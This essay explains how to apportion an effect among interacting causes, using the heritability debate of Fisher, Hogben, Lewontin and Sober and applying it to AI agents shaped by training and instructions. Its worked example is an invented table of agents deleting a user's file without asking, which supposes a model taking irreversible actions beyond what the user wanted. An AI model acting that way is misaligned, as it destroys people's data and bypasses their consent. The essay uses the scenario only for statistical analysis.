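# Dividing an effect among interacting causes: genes and environments, AI training and instructions

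## What it means for two causes to interact

Most outcomes have more than one cause, and people often ask how much each cause contributed. In the best-known version, they ask how much of a person's height is due to genes and how much to food, illness and the rest of the environment. A newer version concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. If an agent deletes a file that its user wanted to keep, how much of that act is due to the company that trained the model, and how much to the person who gave the instructions?

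Much of the long literature on the biological question is about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences in a particular population. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, originally 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that if genes and environment interact, nobody can divide one person's height into a part due to each. The philosopher Elliott Sober later reworked the argument. To judge it or apply it to AI agents, we need an exact definition of "interact".

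### Additive causes and interacting causes

In a loose sense, two causes interact whenever an outcome needs both of them. Nearly everyone in biology accepts that genes and environments interact in this sense. In *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, the philosophers Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) observe that this consensus has not ended the debate over nature and nurture, and that saying only that both are necessary helps to keep it going. An AI agent likewise needs both a model and instructions to do anything, but knowing this tells us just as little.

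Two causes are **additive** when changing one shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the state of the other. If one variety of wheat grows 10 cm taller than another in both a dry field and a wet field, variety and water are additive, even though neither variety would grow without water. If the gap is 10 cm in the dry field and 25 cm in the wet one, the causes **interact**, because the effect of one depends on the state of the other.

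The definition has a simple mathematical form. Write $\mu(a,b)$ for the average outcome when the first cause is in state $a$ and the second in state $b$. As *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models that forecast experimental results, puts it, the causes are additive if

$$\mu(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$. To measure a departure from this, pick a reference state for each cause, $a_0$ and $b_0$, and compute

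$$I(a,b) = \mu(a,b) - \mu(a,b_0) - \mu(a_0,b) + \mu(a_0,b_0).$$

This is the total change when both causes move, minus the changes each produces alone. If the causes are additive, every term cancels and $I$ is zero. Conversely, if $I$ is zero for every $a$ and $b$, rearranging gives $\mu(a,b) = \mu(a,b_0) + [\mu(a_0,b) - \mu(a_0,b_0)]$, where the first term depends only on $a$ and the bracket only on $b$.

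*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same subtraction to language models. It varies three features of a prompt (output format, persona and urgency) at three levels each, which makes 27 combinations. The interaction is the actual score minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. With three causes, this remainder mixes interactions between pairs of features with any further effect that appears only when all three combine.

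### The layers that act on an AI agent

For a plant, the two causes are easy to name. For an AI agent, several parties act on the result at different times.

| Layer | Who sets it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer | Before release |
| Later training | The developer | Before release |
| System prompt | The operator | At any time |
| Rest of the harness | Whoever builds the agent's software: operator, developer or a third party | At any time |
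| User instructions | The person delegating the task | With every message |

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Later training uses examples and rewards to adjust the same weights toward the behavior the developer wants. "Developer training" covers both stages. The operator is the company that deploys the model in a product and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The harness, or scaffold, is all the software around the model: the system prompt, the tools the agent can use, and the rules for feeding results back to it.

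An episode from late 2025 shows how separate a model's training is from its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that appeared nowhere in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The version that Anthropic then published is more than ten times as long as the model's system prompt. The prompt, judging by a line that Lawfare quotes, covers plain matters such as leaving out bullet points when a user asks for none. Operators can also rewrite a prompt quickly, whereas changing the weights takes more training.

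AI companies intend these layers to depend on one another. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes a "layered system" in which operators customize the model within Anthropic's bounds and users adjust it within the operators' bounds. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a similar order of authority, though it calls operators "developers". It separates hard rules, which no operator or user can override, from defaults, which they can. A request for a blunter tone should therefore change what the model does, but a request for help building a bomb should not. The company tries to decide through training how large an instruction's effect will be, which is a deliberate interaction between the two causes. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

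The layers do not always correspond to separate people. A programmer who builds an agent for private use is both its operator and its user, and a Claude model that delegates parts of a job to other copies of itself acts as their operator or user. An agent also reads web pages, files and tool outputs, where it may find instructions that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat such instructions as information, not orders, but they can still affect what the agent does.

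### An invented example

The next table uses two of these layers to show how the arithmetic works. Its numbers are invented, and they give the runs per 100 in which an agent deletes a file without asking. One developer trained Model A to confirm before doing anything irreversible, and another trained Model B to keep going until it finishes the task. Each model does the same job with a plain request, and again with an added instruction not to stop and ask.

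| | Plain request | Told not to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** (trained to confirm) | 2 | 10 |
| **Model B** (trained to press on) | 10 | 50 |

The top-left cell of the table has 2 deletions. Changing only the instruction raises the figure to 10, and so does changing only the model, so each change alone adds 8. If the causes were additive, changing both would add 16, for a total of 18. The actual total is 50, an increase of 48. The remaining 32 deletions belong to neither change alone, and the formula above gives the same figure: 50 − 10 − 10 + 2 = 32. The instruction adds 8 deletions with Model A and 40 with Model B, so how much it matters depends on the model.

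The table describes causes only if the runs in its four cells differ in nothing but the two factors. Real comparisons seldom meet that condition for both factors. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the example of a drug that works better in people of one hair color. If researchers assigned the drug at random, the difference in its effect between the groups is real. But dyeing a patient's hair would not improve the drug's effect, because hair color is only a marker for some genetic difference. The same problem arises when comparing two commercial models. A tester can assign an instruction at random and find that it has a larger effect on one model than on the other. But the models will also differ in size, data and much else, so the test cannot show that training to confirm caused the larger effect.

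### Interaction depends on the scale

So far the arithmetic has used differences. In ratios, the same example shows no interaction. The instruction multiplies Model A's deletions by 5, from 2 to 10, and Model B's by 5, from 10 to 50. Switching from Model A to Model B multiplies the rate by 5 under either instruction. Both changes together multiply it by 25, which is the product of their separate effects.

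The agents were the same in both calculations. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example, in which a driver has to cover 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal when measured in speed, while the travel time they save depends on the starting speed.

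Even in real data, an interaction can be positive when measured in differences and negative when measured in ratios. VanderWeele and Knol take lung cancer figures for smoking and asbestos from a 1986 study. Per 10,000 people, the risk was 11 with neither exposure, 67 with asbestos alone, 95 with smoking alone and 450 with both. The two exposures together add 439 cases, far more than the sum of the 56 and 84 they add separately, so the interaction is positive in differences. The joint risk is about 41 times the baseline, less than the 53 or so that multiplying the separate ratios would give, so the interaction is negative in ratios.

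This is no accident of the data. If both causes have an effect, they must interact in differences or in ratios. Suppose there were no interaction on either scale, and write $p_{00}$ for the baseline rate, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ for the rates with one cause changed, and $p_{11}$ for the rate with both. Then $p_{11} = p_{10} + p_{01} - p_{00}$ and also $p_{11}\,p_{00} = p_{10}\,p_{01}$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

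$$(p_{10} - p_{00})(p_{01} - p_{00}) = 0,$$

so at least one of the causes does nothing. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that the bare fact of interaction on some scale is of little interest. It amounts to saying that both causes matter. A useful claim has to name the scale.

Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Differences are the right choice for counting harm. Dropping the instruction from 100 runs of each model saves 8 files with Model A and 40 with Model B, so someone with time to fix only one of the two deployments should fix Model B's. The ratios don't show this, because both rates fall to a fifth of what they were. Ratios may carry over better from one setting to another. Reviews of medical studies have found that ratios vary less between trials than differences do, though VanderWeele and Knol suspect that weaker statistical power may be part of the reason. They advise reporting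 both scales.

Psychologists have a further problem, because they usually want to learn about a hidden process but can only measure a rate. Loftus (1978) argues in *On interpretation of interactions* that a response probability is interesting only insofar as it reflects some underlying quantity, and that the relationship between the two need not be linear. A researcher who wants to know whether training changed how a model weighs an instruction has the same problem, but the owner of the deleted files does not, because the owner cares about the deletions themselves.

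*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* notes that effects get squeezed near the floor and ceiling of any bounded scale, and this includes rates. A third change could multiply Model A's 10 deletions by 5, but not Model B's 50, because that would mean 250 deletions in 100 runs. Statisticians often avoid the ceiling by using odds, the number of runs with a deletion divided by the number without. In the example, each change alone multiplies the odds by about 5.44, and both together multiply them by 49, well above the 29.6 that 5.44 times 5.44 would give. So the two changes interact when effects are measured as ratios of odds, even though they don't when effects are measured as ratios of rates.

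### Norms of reaction

In biology, the standard way to lay out such results before summarizing them is the **norm of reaction**, the full set of outcomes that one genotype gives across a range of environments. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the idea in 1909, in work on water fleas. Lewontin calls it a "table of correspondence" between the observable trait and each combination of genotype and environment. On a graph, the environments run along the bottom, the trait runs up the side, and each genotype has its own line. The lines are parallel when the causes are additive.

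If a trained model takes the place of the genotype and instructions take the place of the environments, each row of the invented table is one norm of reaction. Model A's line rises from 2 to 10 and Model B's from 10 to 50, so B's line is five times as steep. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the two lines are parallel because both rise fivefold.

Some interactions remain after any such redrawing. Suppose a third developer trained a Model C to treat an order not to ask as a warning sign, so that it deletes the file in 12 runs under the plain request but only 4 under the order. Model A's line rises while Model C's falls, and the two cross. Stretching the vertical axis cannot make them parallel as long as larger numbers stay above smaller ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions nonremovable, and the kind in the table of Models A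 and B removable. A crossing also matters for decisions, because the better choice is different on each side of it. VanderWeele and Knol cite a breast cancer trial in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while every other group did better with it.

Lewontin's drawings use an environment with a natural order, such as temperature. Instructions have no such order, so in a drawing for an AI model only the points are meaningful, and the slope of the line between two of them depends on the order in which someone chose to place the instructions. The gap between two models under the same instruction doesn't depend on that order, but the gaps can change a great deal with the range of instructions. Lewontin describes genotypes that hardly differ across the environments a species usually meets and diverge sharply outside them. Similarly,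 two AI models could both delete nothing under a hundred everyday requests but act differently under unusual ones. A tester who tried only the everyday requests would draw two identical flat lines.

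## The argument that an effect cannot be divided among interacting causes

How much a cause seems to matter can therefore depend on which cases someone happened to test. In 1933 two British biologists argued by letter over what this means for the idea of a percentage "due to heredity". Their letters contained much of what geneticists and philosophers have since said about dividing effects.

### Fisher, Hogben and the fruit flies

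Ronald Fisher, a statistician and a founder of population genetics, introduced **variance** in 1918. The variance of a set of outcomes is their average squared distance from the mean. Fisher preferred it to its square root, the standard deviation, because the variances that independent causes produce add up to the total, so each can be treated as a share of it. Using measurements of relatives, he attributed 54% of the variance in human height to ancestry and 31% and 15% to two other genetic sources, which left nothing for the environment. He thought causes outside heredity were very unlikely to account for as much as 5%.

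Fisher had to take the environment more seriously after 1919, when he went to work at the Rothamsted agricultural research station. *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (Tabery 2007) describes how he and W. A. Mackenzie grew twelve varieties of potato, half of the field with farmyard manure and half without, and in 1923 published the first table of an **analysis of variance**, or ANOVA. This method splits the variation in results into one part for each factor, a part for interaction and a remainder. Fisher warned that if varieties responded differently to manure, a trial under one treatment could not settle which variety was better. But the interaction in the potatoes was no larger than chance would produce, and he repeated that result in his 1925 textbook.

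Lancelot Hogben was an experimental embryologist and a fierce critic of the eugenics movement, which Fisher supported. In February 1933 he asked Fisher what it meant to say that heredity accounts for 90% of the variance. Would the variance fall by 10% if everyone had the same environment, or by 90% if everyone had the same genes? Fisher replied that the two statements were equivalent as long as genotypes and environments were uncorrelated. They would not be equivalent if, for example, people born with browner skin also spent more time in the sun.

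Hogben replied that he was not worried about correlation, and he sent data from Krafka, who had raised two strains of fruit fly at different temperatures and counted the facets in their eyes.

| | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-bar strain** | 189 | 74 |
| **Ultra-bar strain** | 52 | 25 |

In a population with equal numbers of flies in each cell, the variance is about 3,906. An experimenter could remove the environmental differences by raising every fly at 15 °C, which increases the variance to 4,692, or at 25 °C, which cuts it to 600. Killing off one strain removes the genetic differences, leaving a variance of 3,306 or 182, depending on which strain survives. Hogben asked which of these figures had priority as the contribution of heredity or environment.

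Fisher thought such cases exceptional. He said that facet numbers would be easier to analyse if Hogben measured them on a logarithmic scale, and that "you are under no obligation to analyse variance into parts" when it does not divide easily. He had a point about the scale, because low-bar flies have 3.6 times as many facets as ultra-bar flies at 15 °C and 3.0 times as many at 25 °C, so the two lines are close to parallel on a logarithmic axis. If we redo Hogben's sum in logarithms, the variance falls whichever temperature we choose, which removes the strangest part of his result. But it falls by 21% at one temperature and 44% at the other, so the answer to his question still depends on the temperature.

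Tabery argues that Fisher and Hogben had different concepts of interaction. For Fisher, it was a statistical departure from additivity, and a nuisance for anyone trying to divide up variation. Hogben was thinking about development, and believed that a particular genotype in a particular environment can produce something that neither would lead you to expect, and that this was a source of variation in its own right. An analysis of variance picks up interaction in development when both causes vary enough in the sample. Otherwise, the measured interaction can be near zero even though the causes depend heavily on each other. Fisher's finding about his potatoes under his treatments was therefore weak evidence about interaction in general.

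### Lewontin's argument

The dispute resumed in 1969, when the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that IQ was highly heritable among white Americans, that the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans might also be genetic, and that extra schooling had failed to close it. Lewontin replied in 1974 by attacking the statistical method itself.

Lewontin first separated two problems. One is to decide between alternative causes, as when a doctor wants to know whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes acting together with the environment. Researchers can in principle find out which is right. The other is to work out how much each of several causes contributed when they acted together. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one only mixes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, comparing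 the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would not show who did more. Lewontin called such a comparison absurd, and thought it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

Scientists usually get around this by changing the question. They ask how far an individual is from the average, and how much of that distance goes with the individual's genotype or environment. Lewontin writes the standard model as

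$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e.$$

Here $Y$ is the individual's outcome and $\mu$ is the mean of the whole population. $G$ is the mean of everyone with the same genotype, and $E$ is the mean of everyone in the same environment. $GE$ is the average remainder for everyone with the same combination of genotype and environment, and $e$ is what remains for the individual.

We can try this on the invented table of file deletions, in which Model A deleted 2 files per 100 runs with a plain request and 10 when told not to stop and ask, while Model B deleted 10 and 50. If all four cells are equally common, the overall mean is 18. Model B averages 30, and so do runs with the added instruction. For Model B with that instruction, the equation gives

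$$50 - 18 = 12 + 12 + 8.$$

It looks as though somebody has divided the excess: 12 deletions for training, 12 for the instruction and 8 for the interaction. (The interaction was 32 in the earlier calculation because that one started from Model A with a plain request, whereas this one starts from averages.)

Lewontin calls the equation tautological because $GE$ and $e$ are defined as whatever amounts make it balance. Every term is in units of the outcome, such as deletions or centimeters, and none measures how much the environments differed. If $E - \mu$ is small, the environments may have been nearly identical, or they may have been very different and the organisms insensitive to them. An equation with real content would link the outcome to a measured property of the environment, such as temperature. Similarly, if instructions account for little of the variation in what AI agents do, the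 models may ignore instructions, or the users may all have typed much the same thing. If the users did, a new instruction might change the agents' behavior a great deal.

His next complaint is that the result holds only for the mix of cases in the sample. Suppose 90% of deployments use Model B and the two instructions remain equally common. Neither model has changed, and Model B with the added instruction still deletes 50 files. But the overall mean is now 27.6, and runs with the added instruction average 46, so the equation becomes

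$$50 - 27.6 = 2.4 + 18.4 + 1.6.$$

The part for training has dropped from 12 to 2.4 because Model B has become more popular.

The same thing happens to **variance shares**, the fractions of the total variance that go with each factor. Let $p$ be the fraction of runs that use Model B and $q$ the fraction with the added instruction, and suppose that which model a run uses has no connection with which instruction it gets. Then

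$$V_{\text{training}} = p(1-p)\,D_m^2, \qquad V_{\text{instruction}} = q(1-q)\,D_i^2,$$

$$V_{\text{interaction}} = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,I^2,$$

where $D_m$ is the gap between the two models' averages in that mix, $D_i$ is the gap between the two instructions' averages, and $I$ is 32, the interaction from the earlier calculation. When $p$ and $q$ are both one half, each gap is 24. The three variances are 144, 144 and 64, out of a total of 352.

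| Mix of runs | Training | Instruction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and instructions equally common | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 90% use Model B, instructions equally common | 13% | 82% | 6% |
| 90% say not to ask, models equally common | 82% | 13% | 6% |

(Two of the rows add up to 101% because of rounding.) A consultant with the second row could report that agents delete files mostly because of what users tell them, and one with the third row could blame the developers, though both would be describing the same two models. Lewontin calls this kind of result "local". "Population-bound" is a safer term, because Sober uses "local" to mean almost the opposite, a fact about one case that doesn't depend on any others.

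The table also leaves out $e$, the differences between runs of the same model with the same instruction. Each run either deletes the file or doesn't, and if we count single runs in the equal mix, about 76% of the variance lies within the cells. Training and the instruction then account for about 10% each. So these percentages depend on whether the analyst compared single runs or averages of runs, as well as on the mix.

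Lewontin's third complaint repeats Hogben's. Jensen had described the genetic variance as the variation that would be left if the environment were constant. Lewontin replied that nobody can know what would be left without knowing the norms of reaction, the present mix of genotypes and environments, and which environment would be held constant. In the equal mix of agents, the variance between cells is 352. If every user told the agent not to ask, the variance would rise to 400 even though one source of variation would be gone, because the two models differ most under that instruction. If every user made the plain request, the variance would fall to 16.

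These problems are less severe when causes are additive, so Lewontin identified four ways that researchers come to assume additivity.

- Some researchers take additivity to be the simplest hypothesis and expect interactions to be small. Lewontin calls this pure prejudice, and points out that in systems near equilibrium interactions can dominate.
- Others treat an additive model as a first approximation, as when a mathematician replaces a curve by its tangent. But a tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches, so this argument concedes that the result is population-bound.
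- Others run the analysis, find a small interaction and conclude that the causes are additive. The invented table shows what is wrong with this. The interaction share falls from 18% to 6% when Model B takes over the market, although the agents are exactly as interactive as before.
- The last route is convenience. Lewontin accused Jensen of drawing norms of reaction for IQ, without any evidence, in which the better genotypes stay better in every environment.

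He countered the assumption with experiments on fruit flies and wild plants whose norms of reaction crossed. He allowed that variance components are useful for predicting how fast selection will change a population, though researchers need a finer breakdown of the genetic part for this. He advised his colleagues to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities" in human genetics.

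### Sober's correction

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), Sober argued that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing an effect between two causes. The story of the bricks and the mortar suggests instead that we can divide an effect if its causes are additive and can't if they interact. Lewontin encourages this reading when he says that we can assign quantities to causes only if they are "utterly independent".

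He starts by separating two questions, since "how much is due to" can mean either of them. The first is about **contribution**, or how much of the actual effect each cause supplied. The second is about the **difference made**, or how much the outcome would change if we replaced one cause with a specified alternative. The first question has an answer for a particle in Newton's physics that is acted on by both gravity and an electric field. Each produces a force on the particle, the forces are in the same unit, and a physicist can calculate both without looking at any other particle.

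Suppose Jane is 170 cm tall. Her genes and environment do not supply amounts of anything that add up to 170 cm. We can ask how tall she would have been with her sister's genes or a poorer diet, but those questions are about the difference a cause makes, and the answers depend on which sister and which diet we choose. Sober imagines instead that genes and environments both make "height particles", which accumulate in the body. If people grew that way, we could count Jane's particles from each source to find what it contributed. Such a shared unit is called a **common currency**. *Comparing apples with oranges* (Northcott 2005) quotes Sober's condition that the causes "must be commensurable in the way they produce their effects".

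When two causes are additive, changing one makes the same difference whatever the state of the other, but that isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. If the last cell of the invented table were 18 instead of 50, the two causes would be perfectly additive. Switching from Model A to Model B would add 8 deletions under either instruction, and the added instruction would bring 8 more with either model. But we still couldn't determine how many of the 18 deletions Model B's training contributed. The 8 is only a comparison with Model A, whose own training had something to do with its 2 deletions, and every one of the 18 needed both a trained model and a request.

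Even when effects are additive, the variance shares depend on how common each cause is. In this additive table, training and the instruction each account for 50% of the variance when all the models and instructions are equally common. If 90% of runs use Model B, training accounts for 26% and the instruction for 74%. Under additivity, the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so Lewontin's statement that the distributions of genotypes and environments become irrelevant is true of that gap, but not of the percentages.

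Causes that interact can sometimes still be given shares of the credit. Suppose two gunners load powder into the same cannon, one putting in 1 kg and the other 3 kg, and the speed of the ball rises with the square root of the charge. If 1 kg alone gives 100 meters per second, 3 kg alone gives 173, and the two together give 200. That is less than the sum, 273, so the loads interact in their effect on speed. But both gunners added the same thing, so we can still say that the second supplied three quarters of what drove the ball. The angle of the barrel also affects how far the ball flies, but no number of degrees is equivalent to a kilogram of powder, so we can't say how much the angle contributed compared with the powder.

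This changes the role of interaction in the argument. Nobody can divide Jane's height between her genes and her environment because their contributions have no common unit, and that would be true even if every norm of reaction in the species were parallel. Interaction instead affects how we can describe the difference a cause makes. If two causes interact, we have to specify the state of one to say what difference the other makes, and an average over many states will hide how much that difference varies. Showing that training and instructions happen to be additive therefore wouldn't help someone defend a division of credit between a developer and a user. They would still need a common unit for the two contributions.

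A language model works by multiplying numbers derived from its text by its weights, layer after layer, and an instruction affects the output only through those products. Asking how much of a product belongs to each factor is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A network could contain some quantity to which training and instructions each add a separate amount, as genes and environment would if each added its own particles of height to a person, but the multiplication gives no reason to expect one.

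Northcott does not accept Sober's condition. He thinks the test should be whether either cause could have produced some of the effect without the other. Genes and environment also fail that test, so Northcott and Sober agree about Jane.

### Is a population-bound answer still a causal one?

Sober's argument concerns single cases, so a geneticist could accept all of it and still estimate heritability, which concerns only *differences* among people. The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended that practice for decades. His *Making sense of heritability* (2005) argues that measuring the separate contributions of heredity and environment to psychological differences is possible and useful.

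Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, identifies four claims against Lewontin in Sesardic's 1993 paper. The most important is that an analysis limited to one population can still be causal. Most causal findings in science hold against some background, and researchers don't usually withdraw them because the background could have been different. If genetic differences produce differences in height among people in present-day Norway, that is true whatever would happen in a famine. Oftedal accepts this. On her reading, Lewontin wants a causal claim to hold over a range of situations, which is necessary for extrapolating but not for saying that one thing made a difference to another.

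Oftedal is less convinced by Sesardic's next two arguments. Sesardic says that we can apply a heritability estimate to a new population if its environments are close to the old ones, even without additivity. Oftedal asks how anyone would know that they were close. Families in the same income bracket may differ in ways that matter a good deal to IQ, and a change that looks small may have a large effect. (People comparing prompts have the same problem, since there is no agreed measure of how similar two instructions are.) Sesardic also says that additivity is common in human behavior. Oftedal finds that he offers no direct evidence and relies on authors who report that interactions are hard to detect, some of whom simply ignore them. Experiments on simpler traits in plants and animals have found plenty of interaction. She leaves open whether the same is true of people.

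His fourth claim is that heritability is useful, for instance in cancer research, where it can help show which factors deserve further study. Oftedal agrees, and suspects that Lewontin might too, because Lewontin was writing about IQ and school budgets when he called heritability estimates useless.

She explains the quarrel with a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, the key press is the **triggering cause**. The wiring and the software are **structuring causes**, which explain why that key moves the cursor at all. In a heritability study, genetic differences are the triggering causes, and environments and developmental processes are the structuring causes. Sesardic studies the triggering causes while holding the structuring causes fixed, whereas Lewontin focuses on the structuring causes and points out that they can change.

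Dretske's example closely fits an AI agent. The user's request corresponds to the key press, and training has settled how the agent responds to it. But which cause counts as background depends on who is asking. An operator whose product runs on one model can treat the training as fixed and ask what different prompts do. A developer choosing between two training runs has to treat users as the background, and has to consider that they may behave differently from those in its tests. Both can get sound causal answers, but those answers don't divide the effect into shares.

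Correlation, the matter that Fisher first took Hogben to be raising, makes trouble of another kind. Lewontin describes a possible chain from a gene that affects skin color, through discrimination in hiring, to low income. The linear model would report this as heritability of "economic success". Sesardic (2002), in *Heritability and Indirect Causation*, replies that critics who rely on such cases have misunderstood the methods of behavior genetics. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, look for a principled rule instead. When genotypes and environments go together, the variance has an extra term:

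$$V_T = V_G + V_E + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,E).$$

Lynch and Bourrat propose to credit the extra term to whichever side started the association. If parents pass on both their genes and a house full of books, the term is environmental, because the child's own genes did not put the books there. If a child has a gene for liking the smell of books and surrounds itself with them, the term is genetic. By the same rule, if a country kept red-haired children out of school, their poor reading would count as genetically caused. Lynch and Bourrat accept this result and say it seems wrong only because people hear "genetic" as "unchangeable" or "nobody's fault". That may be so, but the convention will mislead anyone who sees the percentage without that explanation.

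In AI, the two causes are likely to be correlated, because an operator who picks a model that presses on will probably also tell it not to stop and ask. Suppose 40% of runs pair Model A with the plain request, 40% pair Model B with the added instruction, and the two mismatched pairs get 10% each. Model A then averages 3.6 deletions and Model B 42. Taken alone, the choice of model accounts for about 73% of the variance between cells, and so does the instruction. Both figures are correct, but they add up to about 147%, so a report that gave only one would leave readers thinking that little was left for the other cause.

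In *Crossing the ‘explanatory divide’* (2015), a commentary on a later book by Tabery, Sesardic returned to Lewontin's charge that these quantities are useless. Tabery treats partitioning variation and working out mechanisms as two legitimate projects, which Sesardic takes as a vindication of the first. He says behavior geneticists left the mechanisms unexplained because nobody yet had the means to study them. He also attributes Lewontin's position to Lewontin's politics. Lewontin was open about his politics, but they have no bearing on whether 3,906 becomes 4,692 when all the flies live at 15 °C. Sesardic has the stronger argument about usefulness, since a number can be useful even if it doesn't carry over to other conditions.

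How well a heritability estimate carries over to new conditions is a matter of degree. *Heritability, causal influence and locality* suggests that Lewontin was objecting, at least in part, to low invariance and low stability, meaning that the relation between genotype, environment and trait does not hold up well when conditions change. On this view a heritability estimate is a causal claim that may hold across many changes in conditions or only a few, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. Oftedal makes the success of such an analysis depend on background conditions staying roughly the same. Human environments can change fast, as Lewontin stressed. Operators can switch prompts and models even faster, and after a switch last month's variance shares describe a population of agents that no longer exists.

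## Measures of influence that do not divide the effect

Someone who wants fewer deleted files only needs to know what would change if the developer or the user acted differently, not how to divide the deletions between them. Philosophers, geneticists and epidemiologists have proposed several ways to measure this, and the next table lists six. It applies each one to the instruction not to stop and ask in the invented example, where that instruction raises deletions from 2 to 10 files per 100 runs for Model A and from 10 to 50 for Model B.

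| Measure | Question | Answer for the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made | How much did it change the outcome, compared with a plain request? | 8 with Model A, 40 with Model B |
| Average effect | How much does it change the outcome across these deployments? | 24 if the models are equally common, 36.8 if 90% use Model B |
| Preventable fraction | What share of the deletions would not have happened without it? | 80% with either model |
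| Range and sign | Does it always push the same way, and how far? | Always up, by 8 to 40 |
| Specificity | How finely does it select among outcomes? | 0.02 bits with Model A, 0.15 with Model B |
| Joint part | How much of the change needs both causes? | 32 of 48 extra deletions |

The example is symmetrical, so the figures for training are the same with the two roles swapped. All six measures still work when causes interact, but each depends on a choice that people tend to leave out when they quote the number.

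### The difference made against a named alternative

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W).$$

Here $E$ is the level of the effect, $C_1$ is the actual state of the cause, $C_0$ is an alternative state, and $W$ is the set of background conditions, which have to be the same in both terms. If the background is Model B and the alternative is a plain request, the instruction makes a difference of 50 − 10 = 40. With Model A, the difference is 8.

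The measured influence of a cause depends heavily on $C_0$, the alternative it is compared with. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, imagines a corn plant 145 cm tall, grown from the most expensive of three strains with the best of three fertilizers. Without genes, or without an environment it could live in, the plant would have no height, so genes and environment each made a difference of 145 cm. But a farmer chooses among strains and fertilizers. The expensive strain added 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains, and the best fertilizer added 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilizers. Some biologists say that genes and environment are inseparable, and others say that one of them matters more in a given field. Northcott thinks both are right because they use different alternatives.

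We can do the same with the agents. Without a model, or without any request, nothing gets deleted, so each made a difference of 50 deletions in the worst cell. Using Model B instead of Model A made a difference of 40, and so did giving the order not to ask instead of a plain request. Now suppose the operator would otherwise have bought Model C, the invented model that treats an order not to ask as a warning sign and deletes only 4 files. Choosing Model B then made a difference of 46, so training mattered more than the instruction. Whether training matters more therefore depends on which other model was on offer.

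An operator with many deployments has to compare mixes of models and instructions. When both models and both instructions are equally common, the average is 18 deletions per 100 runs. Moving half of the Model B deployments to Model A would lower it to 12. Persuading a fifth of the users who give the order to stop giving it would lower it only to 15.6, but persuading all of them would lower it to 6. Northcott describes a farmer who faces the same kind of choice between new seed and new fertilizer. The better purchase depends on how much the available money would change each one, which an analysis of variance can't take into account because it uses only the existing mix.

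The calculation needs only two cells of the table, while an analysis of variance needs them all. The hard part is finding two cells with the same background. An operator who changes models may also rewrite the system prompt, and then someone has to decide whether to count the new prompt's effect as part of the difference the model made.

The alternative also has to include what other people would have done. In an example that Northcott takes from Sober, Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes doesn't. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. Similarly, a user who tells an agent not to stop and ask may change nothing if the operator's system prompt already gives the same order.

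### The average effect over a stated population

If a fraction $p$ of deployments use Model B, the instruction's average effect is

$$8(1-p) + 40p = 8 + 32p,$$

which is 24 when $p$ is one half and 36.8 when it is 0.9. The average effect of one cause depends on how common its partner is. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, illustrate this with a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. On average, striking a match raises the chance of a fire by the probability that oxygen is present, which on Earth is close to 1. The presence of oxygen raises it only by the probability that somebody strikes a match. That is why people blame the match, although the fire needed both.

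This average is easy to measure. An operator could add the instruction to a random half of all requests and compare the results of the two halves, without knowing which model handled which request. Medical trials work the same way, and statisticians call the result an average treatment effect.

*Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics* (Madole and Harden, 2023) describes what we can and cannot learn from an average effect. In the early 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned disadvantaged children to a two-year preschool program or to no preschool. By age 40, those who had attended had over 50% fewer arrests and over 80% fewer charges for violent crime than those who had not. Yet three of the six people with the most criminal charges had attended, and those three had 110 charges between them. The program reduced crime on average, but we can't infer from that average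 what it did for any one child or how it worked.

Madole and Harden argue that genes can be causes in this sense. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so inheritance within a family works something like a randomized trial. If siblings who inherit different variants differ on average in how long they stay in school, the genetic differences caused the difference in schooling. Madole and Harden call both kinds of cause "shallow" because the effect varies from person to person, depends on many other causes, and can be known without knowing the mechanism. Their example of a deep cause is the genetic cause of cystic fibrosis, where two faulty copies of one gene reliably produce the disease and biologists know how.

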